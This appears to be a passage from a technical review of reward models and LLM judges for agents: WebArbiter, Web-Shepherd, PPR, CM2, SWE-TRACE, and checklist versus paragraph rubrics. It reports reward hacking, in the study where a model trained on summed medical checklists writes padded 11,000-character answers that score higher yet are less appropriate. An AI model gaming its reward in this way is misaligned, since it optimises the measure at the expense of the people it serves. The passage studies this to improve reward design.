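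The ten missing tasks add more uncertainty. Leaving them out is fair if a broken website made them impossible, but they should count as failures if the agent crashed or ran out of time. Counting them as failures cuts WebArbiter's lead to 3.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and 4.2 with GPT-4o. Half of the missing tasks are on the map site, where WebArbiter has the higher success rate even though it completed one task fewer than Web-Shepherd.

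Nearly all of WebArbiter's lead over Web-Shepherd comes from shopping tasks, where its agents complete five more with GPT-4o-mini and six more with GPT-4o. On the other four sites together, the difference is one task with each model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning helps in shopping because the tasks depend on searching and interpreting many products. They think checklists do worse on GitLab because the same task can often be done in several ways, and comparatively well in content management because the work follows standard patterns.

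The content management part of this explanation has some support, because a checklist also helped GPT-4o-mini most as a judge there. The GitLab part is based on a difference of one or two tasks. On the map site, Zhang and colleagues credit WebArbiter with nearly doubling the success rate, from 19.35% without search to 38.46%, but Web-Shepherd also raises it, to 35.48%.

Zhang and colleagues ran a stronger comparison entirely themselves, with GPT-4o-mini as a prompted judge. The percentages for this judge are consistent with the same 155 tasks. The GPT-4o-mini agent completes 38 tasks with this judge and 63 with WebArbiter, a gap of about three standard errors. The GPT-4o agent completes 50 and 72, respectively. So WebArbiter is clearly a better guide than prompted GPT-4o-mini, whatever the reason.

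### A partial rerun with different training data

Peng and colleagues later ran the same search with two judges they had trained from Qwen3.5-9B. They trained one on about 10,000 of WebArbiter's training examples and the other on SurfPRM's, which have more tempting wrong actions. Both judges write weighted principles. The averages are percentages and again give each site equal weight.

| Judge | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
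|---|---|---|
| None (copied from Kim and colleagues) | 23.48 | 31.90 |
| Web-Shepherd-8B (copied) | 34.34 | 40.65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with WebArbiter's examples | 32.92 | 38.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with SurfPRM's examples | 36.31 | 46.11 |

The judge trained on WebArbiter's examples does slightly worse than Web-Shepherd's published results with both agents. A judge can therefore learn from WebArbiter's examples to write principles in the same format and still have no advantage over a checklist judge in search. This is not a failed replication of WebArbiter, because Peng and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning stage and used a different base model.

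SurfPRM's examples do better than WebArbiter's, particularly with GPT-4o. The site percentages fit a total of 171 tasks, six more than WebArena-Lite contains, perhaps because some tasks use two sites and count under both. Of these 171, SurfPRM's judge completes 61 with GPT-4o-mini and 78 with GPT-4o, compared with 57 and 64 for the judge with WebArbiter's examples. The first difference could easily be due to chance, and the second is about one and a half standard errors.

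Results for single sites are very noisy. In content management, the agent completes three fewer tasks with GPT-4o-mini after switching to SurfPRM's examples, but seven more with GPT-4o. This is another reason not to give much weight to differences of one or two tasks between WebArbiter and Web-Shepherd.

Neither Peng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues reran the agents without search. Both measured their gains against the figures that Kim and colleagues published, so WebArbiter's 17-point gain for GPT-4o-mini, for example, could partly reflect changes in the websites, the agent's prompt or the model behind the API.

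### Accuracy on fixed tests and success in search

The WebArena steps in WebPRMBench come from the same family of websites as the search tasks, so a judge's accuracy on them ought to predict how much it helps in search. The next table compares the percentage accuracy on these steps with the percentage of search tasks completed, calculated over all tasks instead of by site.

| Judge | Best-of-N on WebArena steps | Success, GPT-4o-mini agent | Success, GPT-4o agent |
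|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd-8B | 43.9 | 34.5 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted by Zhang and colleagues | 56.7 | 24.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with WebArbiter's examples | 68.2 | 33.3 | 37.4 |
| WebArbiter-7B | 68.7 | 40.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with SurfPRM's examples | 70.7 | 35.7 | 45.6 |

Web-Shepherd has by far the lowest accuracy on the fixed test, but it guides agents much better than GPT-4o-mini and about as well as a judge that scores 24 points higher on the test. This supports the suspicion that WebPRMBench understates Web-Shepherd. WebArbiter leads Web-Shepherd by 25 points on the test steps, but by 6 or 7 points in search.

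Web-Shepherd may have learned shortcuts from its training data, such as signs of hindsight in the reasons for correct actions. Those clues are absent during search, because the same agent proposes all five actions and gives its reasons before it acts. Web-Shepherd still helps both agents, so it must have learned something about which actions are useful. Shortcuts could still help explain why its accuracy is around 95% on the WebArena steps in its own benchmark but the success rate in search is only 35%. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because errors add up and the agent may propose no good action.

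The search results are therefore good evidence that a small trained judge helps these agents. Every trained judge in the two tables above raises the success rate, by roughly 6 to 17 points over no search. The evidence about format is much weaker. Principle-based judges range from 2 points worse than Web-Shepherd to 7 points better, and no one has compared a checklist judge with a principle-based judge using the same search and the same training.

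All these trials also use old agents, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, which date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best agents of late 2026. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes for the judge to catch and may propose good actions that a judge with 7 billion parameters cannot recognize as good. The GitLab results are weak evidence of this. GPT-4o completes 56.25% of the GitLab tasks without search, and no judge raises that by even one percentage point. SurfPRM's judge lowers it to 41.18%, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the difference between GitLab and the consumer sites in the training data. Across all the sites, though, the benefit is not clearly smaller for the stronger agent. SurfPRM's judge adds 12.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and 14.2 for GPT-4o.

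### Training search agents with principles

A judge's mistakes in training become part of what the agent learns, whereas a mistake in search affects only one task. Xu and colleagues trained agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and used PPR's judge to score each search. They measured exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

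The paper's main test of principles uses the 3-billion-parameter agent and three sets of mostly simple factual questions (NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA). The full method averages 0.491 and the version without principles averages 0.355. The paper's other results for the same agent and question sets help to interpret that gap.

| Reward used in training | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Final answer only (a method called Search-R1) | 0.429 |
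| Step scores without principles | 0.355 |
| Step scores with principles, from untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.422 |
| Step scores with principles, from PPR's trained judge, no normalisation | 0.384 |
| The same, added to the final reward | 0.446 |
| The same, with ReNorm (the full method) | 0.491 |

Without principles, an agent trained with step scores does 7 points worse than one that learns only from its final answers. With principles but an untrained judge, the two perform equally well. The method does better when Xu and colleagues also train the judge and carefully combine its scores with the outcome. Removing the normalisation lowers performance by almost 11 points, compared with 14 points for removing the principles.

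The full method scores 0.437 on PopQA in the ablation, but the agent with otherwise matching scores in the paper's main results scores 0.424. Using the lower figure would make the average 0.486, which is not an important difference.

It is less clear why the principles help so much. PPR's judge is only slightly better than untrained Qwen3-8B at recognising good steps, scoring 0.613 against 0.590 on NVProcessBench, a benchmark of about 2,000 search runs that Xu and colleagues built. Guessing would score around 0.5, since good and bad steps are about equally common in the benchmark. PPR's judge also has an advantage, because the benchmark's labels come from the same two larger models that supplied its training data, and those models scored steps by the same principles.

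A small difference in a judge's accuracy can lead to a large difference between agents, partly because an unreliable judge can spoil a whole training run. PPR's judge nearly always produces a score in the required format, but during training, untrained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B did so for only 70% to 90% of steps. When the output has no valid score, the agent gets a low reward however good its search was. On the benchmark, Qwen3-235B-A22B often answered the question instead of judging the step and scored 0.116, even though it was one of the two models used to produce the labels. Xu and colleagues also found that training became unstable or collapsed with untrained Qwen3-8B as the judge, but not with PPR's judge.

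The same problem could affect the version without principles. If Xu and colleagues removed the principles from a judge that had learned to use them, its output may have become both less regular and less accurate. Separating the two effects would require training a second judge on the same steps with free-form explanations and checking that it produces valid scores just as often.

The results with untrained judges are also evidence that principles are not sufficient. Xu and colleagues write that existing judges do worse because they lack principled design and proper normalisation, but they also state that the prompted judges received the same prompts and principles as their own. Over all seven sets of questions, the 3-billion-parameter agent averages 0.329 with scores from Qwen3-8B, an untrained judge, 0.327 with final answers alone and 0.375 with PPR. The 7-billion-parameter agent averages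 0.349, 0.376 and 0.400, so it does worse with the untrained judge than with final answers alone.

These experiments provide little evidence about tracking progress over a long task. Xu and colleagues allowed at most two turns on the simple questions, and the agent settled into making one search per question, so the judge mainly assessed whether that search was good. Four of the seven sets contain questions that need several facts, for which the agent could take three turns. Averaged over these four, the smaller agent scores 0.291 with PPR and 0.251 with Search-R1. The larger agent scores 0.316 with PPR, while the outcome-only methods R1-Searcher and ReSearch reach 0.330 and 0.327. PPR's advantage for the larger agent therefore comes entirely from the simpler questions, where credit assignment is least of a problem.

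### Checklist rewards for agents that use tools

In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with checklists. In each conversation, a user makes several requests, which the agent meets by calling tools such as search engines and calculators. Each request starts a new turn, which can take several steps.

GPT-5 wrote a checklist for every turn, based on an existing conversation. Each item is a yes/no question with a condition for passing, examples of failure, a pointer to the evidence and a weight. In one published example, the user wants a social media caption for a van, but only if the payments stay under $500. The payments turn out to be higher, so one item is whether the agent suggested cheaper options instead of writing the caption. It carries 20% of the weight for that turn. Some items depend on others, so an agent cannot get credit for analysing a result before it has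 obtained one.

At every step, a judge with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, decides which items the agent has satisfied so far. Let $\text{Sat}_c(x_s)$ be 1 if item $c$ is satisfied before step $s$ and 0 otherwise. The step earns

$$r_{s,c} = \big[1 - \text{Sat}_c(x_s)\big]\,\text{Sat}_c(x_{s+1}) \prod_{c' \in \text{Dep}(c)} \text{Sat}_{c'}(x_s),$$

where $\text{Dep}(c)$ is the set of items that must come first. The reward is 1 only at the step where the item changes from unsatisfied to satisfied with everything it depends on already in place. Each item therefore pays only once, unlike in Web-Shepherd's score.

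The researchers then compared three ways of using these marks. They could credit the individual steps, score each turn, or add everything up into one reward for the whole conversation. With $L$ turns and weights $w_{t,c}$ that sum to 1 within each turn, the reward for the whole conversation is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{c} w_{t,c} \sum_s r_{t,s,c}.$$

If the agent satisfies items worth 0.6 of the weight in the first of two turns and all the items in the second, it gets $(0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8$.

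Rewarding each step separately produced the fastest improvement at first, but training then collapsed earlier and more severely than with the other two methods. With a single reward for the whole conversation, the agent improved more slowly but kept improving. Zhang, Song and colleagues think that the judge's errors and the simulated tools add noise, which affects training more when each step has its own reward. CM2 is evidence that detailed criteria can produce a useful reward, but its final and best agent was trained with the whole-conversation reward, not with a separate one for each step.

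The training used 8,000 conversations and more than 5,000 tools. Building so many real tools would have been impractical, so a language model simulated them. When the agent made exactly the same call as in the original conversation, it got the recorded response. Otherwise, the model generated one.

The next table compares the resulting agent with versions that learned by imitation. All three trained agents start from the same 8-billion-parameter base model. τ²-Bench tests customer service, BFCL-V4 tests tool calls, and ToolSandbox tests longer interactions with tools.

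| Agent | τ²-Bench | BFCL-V4, several turns | BFCL-V4, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round of imitation | 18.59 | 19.37 | 14.00 | 56.19 |
| Further imitation on the 8,000 conversations | 18.36 | 26.75 | 13.50 | 55.32 |
| Checklist rewards on the 8,000 conversations | 26.76 | 36.50 | 27.50 | 68.20 |
| The judge model itself, used as an agent | 32.03 | 34.25 | 20.50 | 65.24 |

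Checklist rewards beat further imitation by 8 to 14 points. On three of the four tests, the agent also outperforms its judge, so training with a judge's rewards can make an agent better at a task than the judge is. On τ²-Bench the agent still does worse than the judge, which the researchers attribute to conversations much longer than those in training.

A second experiment started from a stronger 8-billion-parameter model and used about 5,000 artificial conversations made for τ²-Bench. The model scored 32.81 when trained by imitation and 41.39 when trained with checklist rewards. One of the largest gains was on telecom tasks, where the score rose from 23.68 to 37.00, although the training conversations covered only airline and retail tools. The agent had evidently learned something more general than how to use those tools.

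But the comparison is with imitation, which reinforcement learning often beats with other kinds of reward too. The checklists also give the agent extra help from GPT-5, because they record what a good answer to each request should contain. To show that the checklist format matters, researchers would need to train another agent on the same conversations, using a judge that had the same reference answers but gave one overall score. Zhang, Song and colleagues argue that yes/no questions make the judge's decisions less random than open-ended scores do. This is plausible, but they compared ways of assigning the reward without comparing kinds of judge.

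### Rubrics for coding agents

In programming, researchers can also measure progress by running tests on unfinished code. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a system for agents that fix bugs in software projects, a job that can take tens to hundreds of steps. They created about 140,000 artificial bugs in 77 projects and kept 60,000 for training.

Because they had planted the bugs, they knew which tests should fail and roughly where the repair belonged. A verifier used this hidden information to choose among proposed actions while a stronger model was producing demonstrations. For an action $a$ after history $h_t$, its score is

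$$S(h_t, a) = \lambda_1 \Delta_{\text{test}} + \lambda_2 \Delta_{\text{scope}} + \lambda_3 \Delta_{\text{patch}} + \lambda_4 \Delta_{\text{info}} - \lambda_5 C_{\text{tok}} - \lambda_6 C_{\text{red}}.$$

The four positive terms reward passing more tests, getting closer to the faulty code, editing it in the right direction and finding useful information. The two negative terms penalise long outputs and repetition, such as rereading a file. An action can count as progress before any test passes, and it can lose points for wasting effort, which Web-Shepherd's formula doesn't allow.

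This verifier can't guide an agent on a real bug, where nobody knows the repair in advance. Han and colleagues instead use a process reward model based on rubrics. During reinforcement learning, it scores intermediate steps, in addition to the reward for passing the tests at the end. The rejected actions from the demonstrations serve as examples of plausible but inferior steps. When the trained agent works on a new bug, the same judge discards weak actions at each step, which avoids running many complete attempts and choosing the best one.

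Han and colleagues report substantial improvements for agents with 4 and 30 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Their system changes the demonstrations, the training reward and the search method together, so the overall gain does not show how much the rubrics contributed. Their one direct comparison of ways to plant bugs shows how much the rest of the system can matter. 50.7% of the bugs were usable when the model planting them could see the relevant tests, compared with 35.0% when it could not.

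## Changing the format while keeping the content

WebArbiter's 19-point lead over its narrative version could come from the content of its justifications or from their format. In 2026 several groups separated the two by giving a judge the same criteria in different layouts. Their judges read finished reports, summaries, essays and chat answers rather than single agent steps, so the results are only indirect evidence about tracking progress.

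### The same checks as a list and as a paragraph

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) graded reports for a task in which an agent inspects a company's cloud account and describes its security weaknesses. They built 12 artificial accounts, each with two correct reports and four flawed ones. Each flawed report has one planted mistake: it misses a weakness, invents one, places one on the wrong resource or exaggerates its impact.

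The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, received a list of the account's true settings, one report and a set of criteria. The criteria took three forms. In the checklist version, a report passed only if the judge answered "Yes" to every check. In the paragraph version, the same checks were written as continuous text and the judge gave one verdict. In the scored version, the judge rated the report from 1 to 5 on each check, and the report needed at least 4 on all of them to pass. The table shows the percentage of correct reports that passed.

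| Criteria | Checklist | One paragraph | Scores from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written checks | 95.8 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Twelve checks written by a model | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

In all six cases the judge also caught every flawed report. It judged the 24 correct reports twice, so the difference between 95.8% and 97.9% is one judgment out of 48. Replacing Sonnet with a smaller or larger Claude model also changed the results by only a few points. The content of the checks made a difference of about 90 points. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the twelve checks from the account settings alone, and many required things outside the task, such as advice on how to fix a weakness.

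Without criteria, every judge passed every correct report. Sonnet also passed every report that missed a weakness, while the smaller Haiku passed 83.3% of those reports and Opus passed 75.0%. The prompt didn't tell them to check for omissions. This "free-form" judge gives only a verdict, so it differs somewhat from the narrative judge of earlier sections. A judge that explained its verdict in prose might notice an omission, but only if it checked for one.

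The hand-written checks had an advantage because their author knew which flaws to expect. Asgari and colleagues therefore added 12 reports that each left out a real weakness the author had not planned for. The hand-written checklist caught none of them, while a checklist revised by Opus caught all 12. Opus had revised it after seeing 36 reports with correct pass/fail labels, and had added an open check for whether the report mentions every other real weakness in the account. This check is close to a principle because its wording would fit any account. A checklist can therefore cover unforeseen problems if one of its items is general enough.

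When Opus reviewed the checklist for ambiguity and gaps over four rounds, it deleted the open check for nearly every account as too vague. The share of unplanned omissions caught fell from 100% to 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another. When Opus reviewed the hand-written checks, it added requirements, mostly for advice on repairs, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% and 11.1%. A model that writes criteria can add standards that the task doesn't have, which may help explain why GPT-4o gained nothing from its own checklists and principles in earlier experiments.

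Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, also changed only the layout. They reformatted existing grading guidelines as lists of sub-criteria and gave them to five judges. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556 on news summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on medical conversations.

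### How the marks combine

A checklist needs an aggregation rule, and "all must pass" becomes harsh as the list grows. Suppose ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, independently of one another. The share of good outputs that pass is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

No single check looks unreasonable, yet together they reject 40% of good work. If the rule allowed one "No", the share would rise to

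$$0.95^{10} + 10 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{9} \approx 0.91.$$

Asgari and colleagues tried this on a checklist that Opus had written for the cloud reports. Allowing one "No" raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, without changing any of the judge's answers. Three rounds of rewording the checks left the share at 5.6%. But with the checklist that Opus revised from labels, allowing one "No" would also pass the 24 of the 72 flawed reports that failed only one check.

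The same researchers also used RAGTruth, a set of answers and news summaries that language models wrote from source texts. Human annotators had marked the statements that the sources did not support. The sample had 80 faithful and 80 unfaithful responses. Opus wrote ten general checks in order of importance. The figures below are percentages under the "all must pass" rule.

| Criteria | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught | Average of the two |
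|---|---|---|---|
| None (free-form verdict) | 80.6 | 88.1 | 84.4 |
| First 3 checks | 77.5 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| First 6 checks | 55.6 | 96.2 | 75.9 |
| All 10 checks | 41.2 | 95.0 | 68.1 |

Three checks do about as well as none, and ten do much worse. One check, which rules out conclusions the source doesn't directly support, failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, depending on the run, because answering from several passages usually takes some inference. Ten checks did less harm on SummEdits, a set of conversation summaries that humans had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. The share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 91.1% to 76.7%, while the share of inconsistent ones caught rose from 76.0% to 83.6%.

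On RAGTruth, the judge passed 75.0% of the faithful responses when it read the same ten checks as one paragraph, instead of 41.2%. Asgari and colleagues attribute this to aggregation, because a judge that reads the standard as a whole does not have to reject a good answer over one borderline inference. The higher pass rate alone doesn't show that the paragraph format is better, because a more lenient judge could also pass more bad answers.

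Even when written as a paragraph, the twelve generated checks for the cloud reports led the judge to reject nearly all the correct ones. A report either recommends a repair or it doesn't, so the judge has little room to be lenient. Writing the criteria as a paragraph seems to help when good work narrowly fails a check, but not when the criteria plainly require the wrong thing.

Strict rules for comparing two pieces of work can also lower a judge's agreement with human raters. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that conservative rules tended to have this effect. One such rule counted an essay as better than another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the separate criteria and the overall grade did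 not cover exactly the same qualities.

A list does have one clear advantage over a paragraph, because its separate marks show where a judgment went wrong. In one test in *Autorubric* (2026), judges had a recall of 0.70 for brevity but only 0.14 for verbosity, a difference that an overall score would have hidden. Asgari and colleagues use the marks to divide blame among the checks. If three checks fail a correct report, each gets a third of the blame. They prove that when every check must pass, this equal split is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit among members of a group. Developers can use this measure to find checks that reject good work and contribute little else.

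### One criterion at a time

A judge can assess all the criteria in one pass or each one in a separate call. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 3,486 decisions about whether a response met one requirement of its instruction. On part of this test, the paper compares the two methods and varies whether the judge writes its reasons before the verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, which is the average of the accuracy on met requirements and the accuracy on unmet ones.

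| How the judge works | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdicts only | 60.95 | 63.40 |
| Whole list, reasons first | 69.90 | 70.44 |
| One criterion per call, verdict only | 68.95 | 75.47 |
| One criterion per call, reasons first | 77.38 | 82.17 |

Judging each requirement in a separate call adds between 7 and 12 points of accuracy, and writing reasons first adds between 7 and 9. Using both adds nearly the sum of the two gains, so criteria and prose can complement each other. It also brings different judges' scores closer together. Three judges of the same responses gave average scores ranging from 55% to 80% when they marked the whole list without reasons, and from 62% to 74% with separate calls and reasons. However, separate calls require nearly five calls per response on average, one for each requirement in the instructions.

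Pan and colleagues' test probably exaggerates the benefit of judging each requirement in a separate call. Four models first marked each whole list, and the researchers kept only the requirements on which the models disagreed. In the easier part of the test, the correct label is the unanimous verdict of the same four models when they assessed each requirement separately. The labels are reasonable, since human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample, but the selection still puts whole-list judging at a disadvantage.

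Other experiments found smaller effects. Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B score essays on five qualities, either one quality per call or all five in one call. On one of their essay questions, separate calls agreed more closely with human raters in eight of ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.05 on Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a cheap classifier that outputs only probabilities could replace a judge that writes an explanation. It compared newer models on 5,003 decisions with human labels, again using both separate calls and whole lists. Two such classifiers were each significantly worse than the writing judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, whether the writing judges used separate calls or whole lists. Accurate marks therefore don't always require a written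 explanation. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) likewise found that more reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency, but its judges already averaged 96.5% accuracy, which left little room for improvement.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to WebArbiter's setting, because its judges choose between two responses using criteria general enough for many prompts. The judge either gives a verdict right after reading the criteria or scores each criterion first. Across seven sets of criteria and three judges, the effect of scoring each criterion first ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 2.7. On average, Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge, gained 1.2 points, and Kimi K2.5, the largest, lost 0.6. Small judges may benefit more from this step, and WebArbiter is smaller than any of the three. But these differences are much smaller than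 the 28 points that separated WebArbiter from its narrative version on unfamiliar sites.

The effect of splitting a judgment into parts also depends on which text the judge splits. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges compare an answer with a reference text. Some listed the claims in the answer and checked each one against the reference. Others listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer covered them. A third group used a general rubric. On ASQA, a test of incomplete answers, the rubric was 7 to 16 points more accurate than listing the answer's claims, but listing the reference's claims was 13 to 21 points more accurate than the rubric. A judge that checks only the claims in an answer can miss what the answer leaves out. On common misconceptions, listing the answer's claims did at least as well as the rubric.

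An agent's checklist works like the reference list because it names what the agent should have done by the end. It should be good at exposing skipped sub-goals if the list is right. The ASQA labels give this approach an advantage because the incomplete answers omit exactly half of the reference's points. In a sample of 60 cases that the researcher labelled by hand with a looser standard of completeness, listing the answer's claims did slightly better than the general rubric.

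### Training against a checklist

A checklist that works well for judging fixed answers can still be a poor reward, because training reinforces whatever earns marks most easily. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied this with medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with checklists of 20 to 30 criteria per question. A judge marked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted sum of the marks.

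The researchers then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria from doctors. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states that the user needs emergency care. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

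The sum creates this incentive because it rewards each criterion regardless of how hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about urgent care. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming one more checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

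Their method, ProRubric, rewrites each checklist as two to five broader criteria. The prompt for this step specifies that each one should be "a paragraph, not a checklist item". Each paragraph describes what a good answer achieves in one part of the consultation and ends with a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for that part. If $I_k$ is the group of original criteria behind paragraph $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the paragraph earns

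$$\tilde{s}_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i.$$

The product is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has three criteria and the model meets each of the first two half the time, independently. Meeting the third then earns the group's credit only a quarter of the time, so the model gains much less from meeting easy criteria in isolation. In practice, the judge reads the paragraph and gives it a single yes or no.

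ProRubric changes the wording as well as the aggregation, so the researchers also trained models on the criteria in their original wording, combined in different ways. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Original criteria, summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, summed, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
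| Original criteria, in groups that must hold in full | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Giving one overall score to the original checklist does as well as ProRubric, so in medicine nearly all of the improvement comes from aggregation and almost none from the new wording. Length alone does not explain the problem, because answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. Awarding partial credit for each paragraph gave about the same result as a strict yes or no (36.3), so the requirement that everything must hold is not essential. In the successful versions, no criterion earns points entirely on its own.

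Wording mattered more in science, where the criteria require derivations instead of mentions. The original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness under any of the other aggregation methods, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. In creative writing, training on the plain sum improved appropriateness by 16.0 points, so summed checklists do not always cause harm. Even with ProRubric, medical answers remain far less appropriate than the untrained model's. They are also about three times as long, because the reward still adds up the paragraphs.

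*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar choice for a medical model. It compares two methods, using terms from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion and a formula combines the marks. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria and gives one score. After 200 training steps, explicit aggregation had the higher raw score on HealthBench Hard, 56.19 against 50.50, but the lower score after an adjustment for length, 3.82 against 31.94. Its answers had grown to about twice the length, and the developers chose implicit aggregation.

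A weighted sum can also give some criteria more influence than its designer intended. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines judges that score each criterion by the probability of a word such as "Yes", as Web-Shepherd does. Suppose that meeting one criterion raises this probability from 0.05 to 0.95, and meeting another raises it from 0.30 to 0.60. The first criterion then has three times the effect on the total, even though the two have equal weight and the judge correctly detects both changes.

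### A paragraph of principles or a list of checks

If these results carry over to agents, rewriting Web-Shepherd's checklist as a paragraph would change little as long as the judge still marked each sub-goal and averaged the marks. Letting the judge read the page and give one overall verdict could change much more. WebArbiter already works this way, since it lists weighted principles but doesn't use a formula to add them up. Aggregation may therefore explain part of its lead over Web-Shepherd, along with its principles and training. Aggregation can't explain WebArbiter's lead over its own narrative version, since both give a single verdict. That lead more likely comes from what the principles made the judge consider and what it learned from the justifications.

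The harm from a bad check also depends on how the agent uses the judge's scores. If every proposed action fails the same unreasonable check, averaging lowers all their scores equally and the ranking stays the same. Under "all must pass", every action gets zero, so the scores can't be used to rank them. If the agent tries again whenever no score is high enough, the bad check could make it reject good actions indefinitely under either rule.

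Averages are least reliable when one requirement should override the rest. Suppose an agent has to buy a nonstop ticket from Boston to Denver for Friday, and the checks are the route, the nonstop flight, the date and the completed purchase. The agent has chosen a nonstop flight for Saturday. Buying it would meet three of the four checks and score 0.75, while going back to change the date would meet two and score 0.50, so an average would favour buying the wrong ticket. An "all must pass" rule would give both actions zero. A judge that considers the four requirements together could reject the purchase because the date is wrong. So could a checklist with dependencies like CM2's, which would give no credit for the purchase until the date is right.

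## Case studies of judgments that went wrong

Zhang and colleagues describe four bad judgments in detail, two by Web-Shepherd and two by WebArbiter, all on GitLab. They chose the Web-Shepherd cases to illustrate the weaknesses of checklists, and WebArbiter gets both of them right. They call the WebArbiter cases recurring patterns but don't report how often they occur or what Web-Shepherd would have preferred in the same situations. The cases help explain how each kind of judge fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

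### A needless menu and an arbitrary merge request

In the first case, the agent is on a project's homepage in GitLab and has to create a milestone, which groups work towards a deadline. "Issues" in the side menu leads to milestones, but Web-Shepherd scores "Project information" higher, which is a detour. Zhang and colleagues explain that checklists favour the usual route through a site, while GitLab often has several routes to the same page.

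Another possible explanation is that Web-Shepherd, which was trained on consumer sites, had not learned that GitLab keeps milestones under "Issues". Kim and colleagues made their training checklists coarse so that they wouldn't favour one route, and an item such as "open the milestones page" does not favour either link. To choose between them, the judge has to predict where each one leads, and a different format would not supply the information it needs.

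In the second case, the agent has to find a merge request (a proposed change to a project's code) from a link that returns a 404 error, check whether anyone has replied, and respond. The current page lists merge requests but doesn't show which one the link refers to. The agent can open one of them or use the search box. Web-Shepherd ranks opening one above searching.

This judgment treats activity as progress. Opening a merge request takes the agent to the right kind of page, which looks like completing a sub-goal, but the agent hasn't confirmed that it's the right merge request. If it carried on, it could reply in the wrong discussion.

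Suppose the checklist has three items: open the merge request, check for a reply, and respond. If the judge marks the first item "Yes" for opening any merge request and "In Progress" for searching, the arbitrary click scores 1/3 ≈ 0.33 and searching scores 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17. If the first item were "identify the merge request that the link refers to", the arbitrary click would deserve a "No" and searching would score higher. Better wording could therefore prevent this mistake without changing the format.

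### Hovering over a link and trusting a wrong number

WebArbiter made its two mistakes during reward-guided search. In the first, the agent has to check the user's to-do list, and the two proposed actions are clicking the "To-Do List" link and hovering over it. WebArbiter generates four principles, gives the most weight (40%) to "Correctness & safety", and selects hovering, with the justification that it "preserves flexibility while gathering information without committing to navigation". But the task requires opening the list, and hovering does nothing on this page.

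Zhang and colleagues blame the text listing of the page, which doesn't show whether hovering has any effect. That is part of the problem, but the judge still had enough information to choose correctly. Opening a to-do list changes nothing and the agent can go back, so there was no danger to avoid. A general principle like caution is useful only if the judge can tell when it matters, as it would for a button that deletes a project.

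The 40% weight may not have decided the verdict, because no program adds up WebArbiter's weights. Changing the weight to 10% in the judge's text and letting the judge continue from there could test this.

In the second mistake, the agent has to set the user's GitLab status to "Enjoying life". One proposed action clicks element 6780, with the stated reason that the "Set status" option will update the status, but the "Set status" element is number 6678. The other action clicks element 6770 to open "Edit profile". WebArbiter lists "Correct element reference" as a principle with 25% of the weight, yet it describes 6780 as "a clickable menu option" and prefers that action, saying it fits the task better.

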